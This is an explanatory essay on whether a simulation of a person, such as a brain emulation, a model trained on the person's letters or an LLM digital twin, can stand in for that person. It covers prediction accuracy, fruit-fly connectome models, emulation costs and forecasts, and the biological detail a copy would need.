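# Can a simulation of a human mind stand in for the person?

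## What it means for a simulation to stand in for a person

A simulation of a person is a model that reproduces some of what that person says, chooses or does. Its builders may start from brain measurements or from records the person leaves, such as writing, recordings, survey answers and past choices. People have proposed using simulations to answer opinion polls, make decisions for someone who is absent, set goals for an artificial intelligence, and survive the death of the body. A model can do one of these jobs well and be useless for another.

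Suppose Judith owns a farm jointly with her brother, and a neighbour has offered to buy the lower field. The offer lapses at noon tomorrow. The sale needs Judith's agreement, but she is at sea, where nobody can reach her. Her brother has three possible substitutes for her. A laboratory scanned her brain last year and can run a working copy of it on a computer. A software firm has built a model of her from forty years of her letters. A polling organisation has her answers to a few hundred survey questions, which it can give to a language model (the kind of program behind AI chatbots) and instruct it to answer as she would. Nobody can yet make a brain copy like this one, but a competent programmer could build the other two in a week or so.

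### Predictor, delegate, successor

Judith's brother may only want to know what she would say, so that he can decide whether to pay for a survey of the field. For that he needs a *predictor*, which estimates her counterfactual judgement, the one she would make if someone asked her under stated conditions (for example, that she knows the price and knows about her brother's debts). Or he may want to settle the matter. For that he needs a *delegate*, a substitute whose answer counts as Judith's consent, so that the neighbour can rely on it. Or the ship may have sunk, and the family may wonder whether the copy in the laboratory is Judith, or continues her in whatever way matters, and so owns half the farm in its own right. If so, the copy would be a *successor*.

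Predicting a person's decisions accurately does not by itself give a predictor the authority to make them. Judith's oldest friend may be almost certain that she would refuse to sell the field, but the friend's word would not bind her. Authority comes from some act or rule, such as Judith signing a power of attorney, a court appointing a guardian, or a partnership agreement setting out who decides when a partner is away. Authority also does not require accurate prediction. If a solicitor with a power of attorney sells the field on a mistaken view of Judith's wishes, the sale may well stand. If the brother and sister had agreed to toss a coin whenever one of them was away, the toss would settle the matter even though it would not predict what the absent one wanted.

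Nobody supposes that the solicitor becomes Judith by acting for her. It is more tempting to think that a perfect match would. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation as Chalmers and, on his view, the same conscious states, yet if someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers dies. He concludes that sameness of organisation cannot by itself guarantee sameness of person. In another of his cases a computer copy, DigiDave, runs while the original, BioDave, is still walking about. Chalmers finds it natural to hold that BioDave keeps Dave's claim to his possessions and his friends, and that DigiDave, who presumably has some rights, does not have those. If Judith's ship docks safely, the brain copy is in DigiDave's position. It may give her answers word for word, and the deeds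 still name her. (Chalmers is undecided about what happens when the original brain does not survive the copying.)

A genuine successor need not predict the original person's answers well. Judith at seventy is the same person as Judith at thirty, but would answer many questions differently. A copy that began as an exact match and then ran for ten years in a laboratory might also answer differently, because it would have had ten years of its own experiences.

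*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which set the terms for much of the later discussion of brain copying, includes a table of separate success criteria. One criterion is that the copy's activity resembles that of a particular brain more than that of any other. Others are that the copy can fill a social role, that it has the same kind of subjective experience, and that it counts as a continuation of the original mind. In the limiting case of the social criterion, people who know the person cannot tell the copy's responses from the original's. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that the relation between these criteria was not obvious. They left the social, conscious and personal criteria out of their analysis and concentrated on the engineering.

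### Where the question came from

That document grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, at which specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what it would take to model a brain one-to-one. The organisers deliberately kept identity and ethics off the agenda. Philosophers discuss the same technology as uploading, the transfer of a mind from brain to computer, and are interested in the simulation as the person's successor. Chalmers reduces the prospective uploader's worry to whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. He also lists "reconstructive uploading", in which someone rebuilds the structure of a mind from records, without needing the brain.

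Survey researchers took up simulation as a way to predict people's behaviour. The Simulmatics Corporation, an American data firm, was founded in 1959 on the promise of analysing behaviour by computer, and is best known for its work on the 1960 presidential election. Researchers now use language models. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a trial by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and answers the title's question "not really". The trial's set-up is close to Judith's third substitute. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each human respondent had a counterpart in the model, which received the person's demographic profile and 71 variables from an earlier survey. The counterpart then took the new survey one question at a time, with the same questionnaire version, language and randomisation of question order as the person.

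A separate line of work, on what goal to give a powerful AI, needs a stand-in closer to a delegate. Indirect normativity defines the AI's goal as whatever some specified process of human reflection would conclude. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the value of a possible world is how good the author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal precise, but doubted that the result was an adequate solution to the control problem.

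### Simulation and emulation

Judith's substitutes also differ in what happens inside them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws the standard distinction between simulation and emulation. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. An *emulation* matches the outputs by carrying out the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail. "Simulation" is the general word here, and an emulation is a simulation that meets this extra condition.

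Sandberg and Bostrom put the distinction in mathematical form. Let a system have a state *x*, which changes from moment to moment by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and which produces outputs *O* through a function *g*:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

For Judith, *x* is the state of her brain at a given moment, *I* is what she sees and hears, and *O* is what she says and does. A second system, with its own rule *F*, simulates hers if it starts from nearly the same state and gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same series of inputs. It emulates hers if *F* is also the same as her rule *f* when each state of one system is paired with exactly one state of the other.

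The definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that a tiny initial difference between two networks grows until they no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, that the model's error should be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy might then say something Judith did not, but only something she could have said if the noise in her brain had been different.

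Descriptions of a brain's internal dynamics usually begin with the *neuron*, a cell that takes in signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when those signals add up to enough. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A *synapse* is a junction where one neuron acts on another. Synapses vary in strength, and some excite the receiving neuron while others inhibit it. Experience changes synapses, which is a large part of how a brain learns. A *connectome* is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses, and an adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to the website of the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Researchers have complete connectomes only for animals on this small scale, and they make them from dead tissue, so Judith's scan is fiction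 for now. Even a perfect map would leave out much of how each neuron behaves, so modellers also want recordings of activity in the living brain.

A *language model* is a program that learns from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. If that text describes a person, the model can continue in that person's voice. The description is called a *persona*. A *digital twin* is a model that has been given data about one real individual and asked to answer as that individual.

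Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary holds far less information than it would take to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A model trained on Judith's letters has the same weakness. Perhaps her father once turned down an offer for that very field and she has never written about it. The model has no access to that episode, which may decide her choice. The argument doesn't establish how often such missing information matters, and for many questions it may hardly ever matter.

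A predictor may not need to be an emulation. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame rather than a bird's muscles and feathers. An aeroplane is good enough for crossing the Atlantic, but we can learn little from it about how a gull will handle a gust.

Emulation doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Zanichelli and colleagues list the properties a model needs to count as a "minimal brain emulation", including an accurate connectome, but add that a model can have them all without being faithful. Faithfulness is a separate, quantitative measure of how well the model's predictions fit the biological original. A copy of Judith's brain with the wrong synaptic strengths would work the way a brain works, but its answers wouldn't resemble those of Judith or any other particular person. Schons expects the first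 human emulations to be generic because their makers will have to pool data from many individuals.

### Close enough for what?

Suppose the brain copy, the letters model and the digital twin all advise against selling. We can't judge whether any of them is close enough to Judith until someone specifies a task and how much error is tolerable. Sandberg and Bostrom note that an emulator of an ordinary computer can skip many of the original machine's steps and still reproduce the result of a calculation, but may have to model the electronics in detail to reproduce an analogue video effect. Even the meaning of "whole" in "whole brain" depends on a chosen threshold. The full text of the 2025 report counts a model as whole-brain if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, while the report's website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

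How consistently Judith answers the same questions limits how much precision it makes sense to expect from a simulation of her. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave 1,052 American adults questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances. Two weeks later, the participants answered the same questions again and matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time, a measure called *test–retest consistency*. The mismatches come from real changes of mind, uncertainty, and measurement error.

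Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers. The best prompted simulation in the study matched people's answers 72.8% of the time, or about 92% as often as people matched their own. Both numbers describe the same performance, but the second sounds much better. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, gives the same warning about an earlier figure of 85% from this line of research. That figure is also a share of people's own consistency, and the raw rate of agreement was lower.

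Test–retest consistency is a benchmark that a simulation can exceed. Suppose a respondent gives her usual answer to each yes-or-no question 89% of the time and the other answer 11% of the time, at random. If she answers the same questions twice, her two sets of answers will agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). A model that always gave her usual answer would agree with either set 89% of the time. It would match her record more closely than she does, even with no information about her that she lacks.

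The same model can be judged differently depending on the task. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five economic games for real money, and no prompted simulation predicted individual choices better than the sample average did. This result matters for Judith's brother, whose question is about money. *Identity from the Outside* adds that matching recorded answers is a narrow achievement, since it does not test whether a model could pass for the person in conversation, with people who know her well, or over a long period.

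Polling organisations can tolerate errors that Judith's brother cannot. Suppose 60 people in a hundred favour some policy, and a model also predicts 60 supporters, but not the same 60. The poll is exactly right, though the model may be wrong about as many as 80 of the hundred individuals. A model can also be right about most individuals and wrong about the group. If 90 in a hundred say yes and the model answers yes for everybody, it is right about 90% of the individuals but leaves out the minority who say no.

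When a simulation acts as a person's delegate, how much error is tolerable depends on who a mistake would harm and whether it can be undone. A model that is right four times in five may be good enough to decide whether to pay a surveyor. If the same model is used to sell the field, Judith bears the one-in-five risk of a mistake, and she won't find out until she gets home, when the sale may be hard to reverse.

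## Building a working copy of a brain

The copy of Judith's brain is the only substitute her brother can't order. To make it, researchers would have to record her living brain's activity, map its wiring, and run a computer model that fits both. They can do much of this in very small animals, but only small parts of it in mice and people.

### Recording, mapping and running

Most large recordings of brain activity use *calcium imaging*. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when calcium enters them, as it does when they fire, and film the glow through a microscope. The signal is slow, and the microscope typically takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second, so individual pulses blur together. Electrodes time each pulse to within a millisecond, but usually record only a few hundred or a few thousand neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one large study in which experimenters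 filmed about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 worms, for 16 minutes per worm. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of the neurons of any animal at once.

Recordings fill in what the wiring leaves out, and modellers also need them to check the finished model.

Mapping comes after death. Technicians harden the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron's branches from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. This *proofreading* has historically cost more than everything else. Zanichelli and colleagues give these figures for the five animals they surveyed:

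| Animal | Neurons | Volume | Best recording | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | 0.002 mm³ (whole body) | about half the neurons | complete, in about ten datasets |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | about 80% of the brain | whole brain imaged, tracing under way |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | tens of thousands of neurons | complete, one male and one female |
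| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | about a million neurons | 1 mm³ of visual cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | small patches, in patients | about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex |

The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain. Software identified some 16,000 neurons in it, of which people have fully proofread 104.

An image of a whole human brain with a point every 10 nanometres would take up 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), according to the report's website. The full text gives 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, apparently because it allows two bytes for each point and the website allows one. Compression could help a lot, since the best recent methods shrink such data up to 128 times. Running a model of that size would take 1 to 3 petabytes of working memory and about 10¹⁹ arithmetical operations a second. Memory and the speed at which chips can exchange data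 are now tighter limits than arithmetic.

Zanichelli and colleagues say a minimal brain emulation needs an accurate connectome and nearly all the neurons. It also has to distinguish between types of cell, treat each neuron as at least a point that adds up its inputs, and run on the timescale of the pulses. The website's version of this list doesn't mention learning. In his own essay, Schons, one of the report's authors, also requires hormones and similar chemical influences, some brain cells other than neurons, and *plasticity*, the changes that activity makes to the wiring. He knows of no model that has all of these.

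### A model neuron

The simplest neuron in common use is the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron. It has no shape, only a voltage *v* across its outer membrane, which rises with input and leaks away without it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used this version:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

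*V*₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV), and *g* is the effect of recent input on the voltage. In the first equation, the voltage *v* moves towards *V*₀ + *g* at a rate set by *T* = 20 milliseconds. In the second, *g* fades faster, with *τ* = 5 milliseconds. Each time an upstream neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two cells, or falls by the same amount if the synapses are inhibitory, after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. When *v* reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and stays unresponsive for 2.2 milliseconds.

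Suppose neuron A acts on neuron B through 40 excitatory synapses. One pulse from A adds 40 × 0.275 = 11 mV to *g*. Because *g* decays before B has risen far, B peaks only 1.7 mV above rest, about nine milliseconds after the input arrives. If *g* did not decay, B would climb towards −41 mV and fire on the way. Four neurons like A, firing together, bring B to −45.07 mV, just short of firing, and a fifth makes it fire. A alone could also make B fire by pulsing about 125 times a second, because each pulse would then arrive before the effect of the previous ones had leaked away.

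### The fly's wiring as a running model

Shiu and colleagues built 127,400 of these neurons, one for each neuron in a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, and gave them all identical properties. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses. They made each connection excitatory or inhibitory according to the sending neuron's chemical messenger, which other researchers had used software to predict from the microscope images. Voltages and time constants came from earlier work on flies. The only number left to adjust was the 0.275 mV per synapse.

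No neuron in this model fires until someone stimulates one. The experimenters made selected sensory neurons fire at a fixed rate and tracked where the activity spread. Activity from the sugar-sensing neurons reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring and in 1 of 100 runs with randomly shuffled connection strengths.

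Some predictions were hard to guess from the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group activated the grooming neuron strongly. The researchers then switched on each group in living flies, using light on genetically altered neurons, and found the same difference. The model also correctly predicted that certain taste neurons, which earlier work had linked to attraction to weak salt, would suppress feeding.

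Shiu and colleagues could check 164 of the model's predictions by experiment, and 91% of these were correct. Most were about whether a particular type of neuron responds to something or affects a movement. Press accounts put the model's accuracy at either 91% or 95%. Futurism, for example, reported that it predicted the motor behaviour of the simulated fly with 95% accuracy, which is a broader claim than the one Shiu and colleagues tested.

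The figure of 95% seems to come from one experiment within that total. The researchers switched on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. Of the model's 11 predictions of movement, 10 were correct, as were 91 of its 95 predictions of no movement, which makes 101 out of 106, or 95%. But most of these types don't move the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have scored 87%. The model's results for the 14 types that do move it are more informative. It identified 10 of them and wrongly predicted movement for one other type. Its accuracy on the predictions outside this experiment was 84%.

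I don't think even the 84% measures how closely the model behaves like a fly, because nobody compared the two over a period of ordinary behavior.

Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model's firing rates to be right either. Some of its wrong predictions have a likely explanation. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but not the model. Phantom probably works by silencing a neuron that normally keeps others from firing, but all neurons in the model start out silent, so it has nothing to silence. Another type, Usnea, seems to rely on slower chemical signals that the model leaves out.

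### A body for the fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this brain model to a simulated body. The company announced on 8 March that it had uploaded a fruit fly, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. Eon's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), followed two days later and makes much more modest claims. In the video a fly walks towards food, stops to clean itself when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and eats.

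The program runs in 15-millisecond steps. Contact with sugar or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons, and the brain model computes its response. Software then reads a few *descending neurons*, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into movement. The movement changes what the fly senses in the next step.

A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons. Eon uses two for steering, one for forward speed, a few for grooming, and MN9 for eating. Its engineers set by hand how strongly each one affects the body. Separate controllers, already trained to imitate walking flies, move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Eon also runs a model of the fly's visual system, but calls its activity "decorative" because it hardly influences behaviour.

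The lifelike gait is therefore poor evidence about the brain model. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues demonstrated this. They attached a simulated roundworm nervous system to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The fly body walked, even though worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia research campus in Virginia, argues that a random network might have done as well in Eon's fly, and that Eon has not published enough detail for others to tell. Shiu conceded that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Turaga's objection is strongest for walking, because the shuffling test on the original model had already shown that the real connection strengths matter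 for feeding.

Eon's map also left out the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. A map published on 3 September 2026 includes it. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map covers more than 166,000 neurons, all from one male, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. Modellers can now trace a command from the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles, a connection Eon had to invent.

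Within days, programmers were using the male fly's connectome to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one project in which each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, and the resulting activity operates the controls. In another, the network controls Mario, who jumps around and keeps bumping into walls.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined how such demonstrations work. Most of those whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The one in his title, a rhythm game, makes little use of what is on the screen, and its creator said it had learned a single track too closely to cope with others. Other projects train a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjust the connectome's connection strengths until the score improves. In these projects, Mineault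 writes, "the connectome is beside the point". A simple check would be to swap in a scrambled connectome, since a score that held up would show that the skill came from the training.

Shiu's model doesn't learn, because its connection strengths are constants. The effect of a pulse fades within a fraction of a second. Eon says its fly largely lacks plasticity and learning too, along with hormones and internal states such as hunger. The Doom project stimulates two dopamine neurons whenever the player takes damage, as a kind of punishment. But a wiring map doesn't specify how dopamine should alter a synapse, so a programmer has to supply the rule.

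A copy of Judith with fixed connections might still have her old memories, if the map captured them, but it could not form new ones. If her brother explained the neighbour's offer, the copy would retain no trace of the conversation once the activity died down. Mineault notes that wiring drives much of what a fly does and varies little from fly to fly, whereas the mammalian cortex depends far more on learning. Leaving out plasticity would presumably impair a human copy much more than a fly copy.

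### Digital twin brains

Work on whole human brains starts from scans of living people, which are too coarse to show individual neurons. A *digital twin brain* is a model fitted to measurements of one person's brain and updated as new measurements arrive. (It is unrelated to the language models called digital twins.) *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain* (2024) describes a typical one. The modellers divide the brain into 378 areas and fill each with integrate-and-fire neurons, four excitatory for every inhibitory one, wired at random within the area. Areas with more grey matter get more neurons. They then tune the network until its activity matches brain-imaging data. The model has 9.45 million neurons, about one for every 9,000 in a real brain.

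An earlier paper on the same kind of model, *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), includes a test that sounds close to what Judith's brother wants. A volunteer in a scanner looked at 18 pleasant scenes and rated each from 0 to 10. Ratings calculated from the digital brain's activity correlated with the real ones at 0.655, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. However, the researchers had driven the digital brain with inputs derived from scans of the volunteer doing the task. The test therefore didn't involve predicting the volunteer's reaction to a new scene, because the scanner had already measured the reaction. The same method couldn't be used to predict Judith's response to the neighbour's offer, because there is no scan of her considering it.

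Adding neurons doesn't solve this. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated all 86 billion neurons of a human brain on 14,000 graphics chips. Schons reports that the model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, which works out to about ten hours of computing. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

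Such models may also capture little of the individual. Researchers who recently published a study in *Nature Neuroscience* write in MedBound Times that most current brain twins match a person's brain barely better than they would if built with a random stranger's wiring. That would rule out such a model for Judith's brother, even if it were valuable in medical research.

In a 2026 review, Ruohan Zhang and colleagues propose grading these models by the data behind them. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* summarises their "measurement-defined emulation scale", on which the fidelity a model can reach depends less on the number of simulated neurons than on how fine-grained, complete and easily updated the measurements are. By that standard, the Fudan model is much less impressive than its size suggests. The fly model has fine-grained and nearly complete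 wiring data, but nobody can update it because the original fly is dead.

No single method gives all three qualities for a living person. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a human digital twin brain to combine electron microscopy of small regions, statistics on cell types and circuits, and an MRI scan of the whole brain. The scan would make the model specific to the individual, but most of the microscopic detail would have to come from other people, because electron microscopy requires tissue removed during surgery or after death.

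Zhang's group also looks forward to models that researchers continually check against the living brain and correct. Exin, a San Francisco start-up, tried something similar on a mouse in late 2026. *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company connected the AI model Claude Opus 5 to one living mouse for three nights. The AI received the mouse's brain waves, muscle signals and movements, and chose what the mouse would see and hear. Before each stimulus it simulated the mouse's response, then compared the simulation with what happened and revised its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone. Predictions improved from night to night, though Exin's chief executive says that single responses and new kinds of stimulus remain hard to predict. The model predicts the responses of one mouse and contains no map of its neurons.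 The most detailed models of mouse circuitry still cover only parts of the brain. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, mentions one that covers 230,000 neurons in a column of visual cortex.

### Costs and dates

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough. He points to three advances. A gel swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can do the imaging. Protein labels give each neuron its own colour, and Google has developed better tracing software.

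The trend supports him, but costs still have to fall a long way. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping each neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Proofreading a human brain by hand is not feasible. Experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calculates that a whole brain would need 300 billion hours at that rate.

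The same essay estimates that a finished human emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of AI chip, and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. The chip count agrees well with the report's memory figure of 1 to 3 petabytes, which would fill 12,500 to 37,500 H100s at 80 gigabytes each.

The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human brain in a few decades. *大脑模拟现状 2025 速览* (2025), the Chinese summary of the 2025 report, estimates that a serious attempt to emulate an insect brain would cost more than $100 million, and a mouse brain more than $1 billion. A human project would need more than $10 billion and an international consortium, which the summary doesn't expect for another decade or so. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says that experts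 forecast a human emulation no earlier than the mid-2040s, and that they generally mean a few seconds of simulated activity.

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*. Sceptics also often point out that biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 and there is still no convincing digital worm, as Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. His colleagues reply in the 2025 report that the early worm projects lacked data on how the neurons behave, and that the tools for collecting it have only recently matured.

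That reply is reasonable for worms and flies but less reassuring for people, because recording faces physical limits that mapping doesn't. Microscopes can spend years mapping dead tissue, but a living brain has to be recorded while it is active, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording at the level of single neurons to remain extremely difficult in mammals. They plan to learn in small animals how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply that rule to larger brains. Nobody has found such a rule yet, and the forecasts for humans depend heavily on it.

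Human emulation might arrive before the mid-2040s if somebody builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The mid-2040s date assumes that nobody does. According to the same essay, emulation should follow such AI within several years, but probably not within months, because researchers would still have to test their methods on mice, and to prepare, slice and scan a human brain. The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks, and extra machines don't shorten it.

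## How much biological detail a copy needs

The fly model gives every neuron identical properties and still predicts some of what a fly does. That level of detail might be enough for a copy of Judith, or the copy might need the exact chemistry of every synapse. Most people who hope to build such a copy assume that the detail required lies somewhere between whole neurons and single molecules.

### When finer facts average out

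Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption *scale separation*. It holds at a given level of description if a modeller can replace all finer facts with averages without changing any behaviour that matters. Let *x* be the complete physical state of Judith's brain, and let *c*(*x*) be a coarser description of it, such as the voltage of every neuron and the strength of every synapse. Scale separation holds at that level if, for any input *I*,

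*P*(behaviour | *x*, *I*) ≈ *P*(behaviour | *c*(*x*), *I*)

The left side is the probability of each thing Judith might do, given every physical fact about her. The right side is the probability given only the coarser facts. If the two sides are equal, the copier can ignore whatever *c* leaves out.

Some systems behave the same way even when their molecules are arranged differently. The pressure of air in a tyre depends on how many molecules there are, how fast they move on average and how much room they have, not on where any one of them is. Computers are similar, because engineers design chips so that small changes in voltage don't turn a 0 into a 1. Nobody designed the brain that way, so the case for brains needs a different argument. The usual argument is that brains are warm and wet, their molecules jostle constantly, and cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks. Yet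 a person still has the same memories and much the same opinions a month later, so whatever preserves them can't depend on the exact arrangement of molecules.

That argument is good for lasting traits but weaker for a single decision, which takes seconds and may depend on something that would have been gone a minute later.

Researchers could refute scale separation at a given level by finding two brains that match at that level but behave differently, in a way that no additional averaged quantity explains. One such finding would only mean that builders had to copy the brain in finer detail. The project would fail if the same thing happened at every level a scanner can reach. In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, most participants put the cut-off somewhere between a network of firing neurons and a model that also tracks the chemistry inside each cell. A few thought that builders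 might have to model the states of protein complexes.

### Different settings, the same behaviour

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a small cluster of neurons in a lobster's stomach. The cluster produces the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) investigated how precisely a lobster has to tune these neurons. They reduced the circuit to three model neurons and seven synapses, then chose five versions of the first neuron, five of the second and six of the third. Four of the synapses could each take five different strengths, and the other three could each take six. They simulated all 5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 combinations.

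About a fifth of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test, which a circuit passed only if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, all fell within the normal range in recordings from 99 lobsters. Of all the circuits, 452,516, or 2.2%, passed. These included all 150 combinations of neurons. Six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to the strongest value tested, and only one had to be weak. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every strength the researchers plotted differed at least threefold.

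Biologists call this *degeneracy*, meaning that many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. *Inconvenient Truth to Principle of Neuroscience* (Calabrese, 2018) describes it as a broadly accepted principle. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, had earlier questioned whether a database of models can show that real lobsters are built with such varied settings. Even if all lobsters were alike, copying one would still be a problem, because a single recording of its rhythm would fit hundreds of different models. Prinz and colleagues took a fast, a medium and a slow rhythm from the circuits that had passed, and found 534, 633 and 207 circuits, respectively, that came within 10% of them on all 15 features.

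Because of degeneracy, a copy whose settings differ from the original's can match its behavior under some conditions but not others. Suppose a signal passes through two synapses in a row, which multiply it first by *a* and then by *b*. An experimenter who measures only the input and output learns that *ab* = 6. A model with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 fits every measurement, and so does one with *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. If a drug then raises *a* by 1, the first model multiplies the signal by 9 and the second by 12.

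In real brains, changes like this are constantly caused by *neuromodulators*, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how neurons and synapses respond. Prinz and colleagues noted that fewer of their circuits might have passed if the test had also required them to work under a range of neuromodulators. Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, point out that neurons with very different settings can behave alike in isolation but respond unpredictably to the same disturbance. If a laboratory scanned Judith on a quiet morning, it might build a copy that matches her perfectly on quiet mornings but could still respond differently from her after a sleepless night.

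Fyon and colleagues also avoided the problem for one simple behaviour. They simulated 200 networks that control a four-legged gait, with some settings varying as much as fivefold between networks. Instead of applying the same chemical change to every neuron, a controller monitored each neuron and adjusted it until it fired in the required way. The networks then switched reliably from a gallop to a trot. If living brains regulate themselves like this, a copy that includes the regulation might tolerate errors in its settings that would ruin a copy without it. But the controller needs a target firing pattern for each neuron, and those targets are easier to specify for a gait than for an opinion.

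### Recording a few neurons, or reading the molecules

A connectome rules out many of these models, but often not enough of them. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem using pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network represents the brain. A "student" network has the same wiring but isn't given the properties of the teacher's neurons, such as how strongly each responds to input. The researchers trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

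The preprint *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that wiring alone often doesn't determine a network's activity, even when the network has a specific task to perform. Recordings from a small share of the neurons can remove the ambiguity. The number of recorded neurons the model needs depends on the *dimensionality* of the activity, roughly the number of independent patterns needed to describe it, and not on the size of the network. Without the wiring, the model failed to predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

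This result is encouraging for brain copying, since nobody can record all 86 billion neurons in a human brain. But the student was the same kind of network as its teacher, with only the settings unknown, and no real modeller has that advantage. Nobody knows the dimensionality of the activity behind a lifetime of human decisions either, but it is probably far higher than in the fly circuits that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used as teachers, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of direction.

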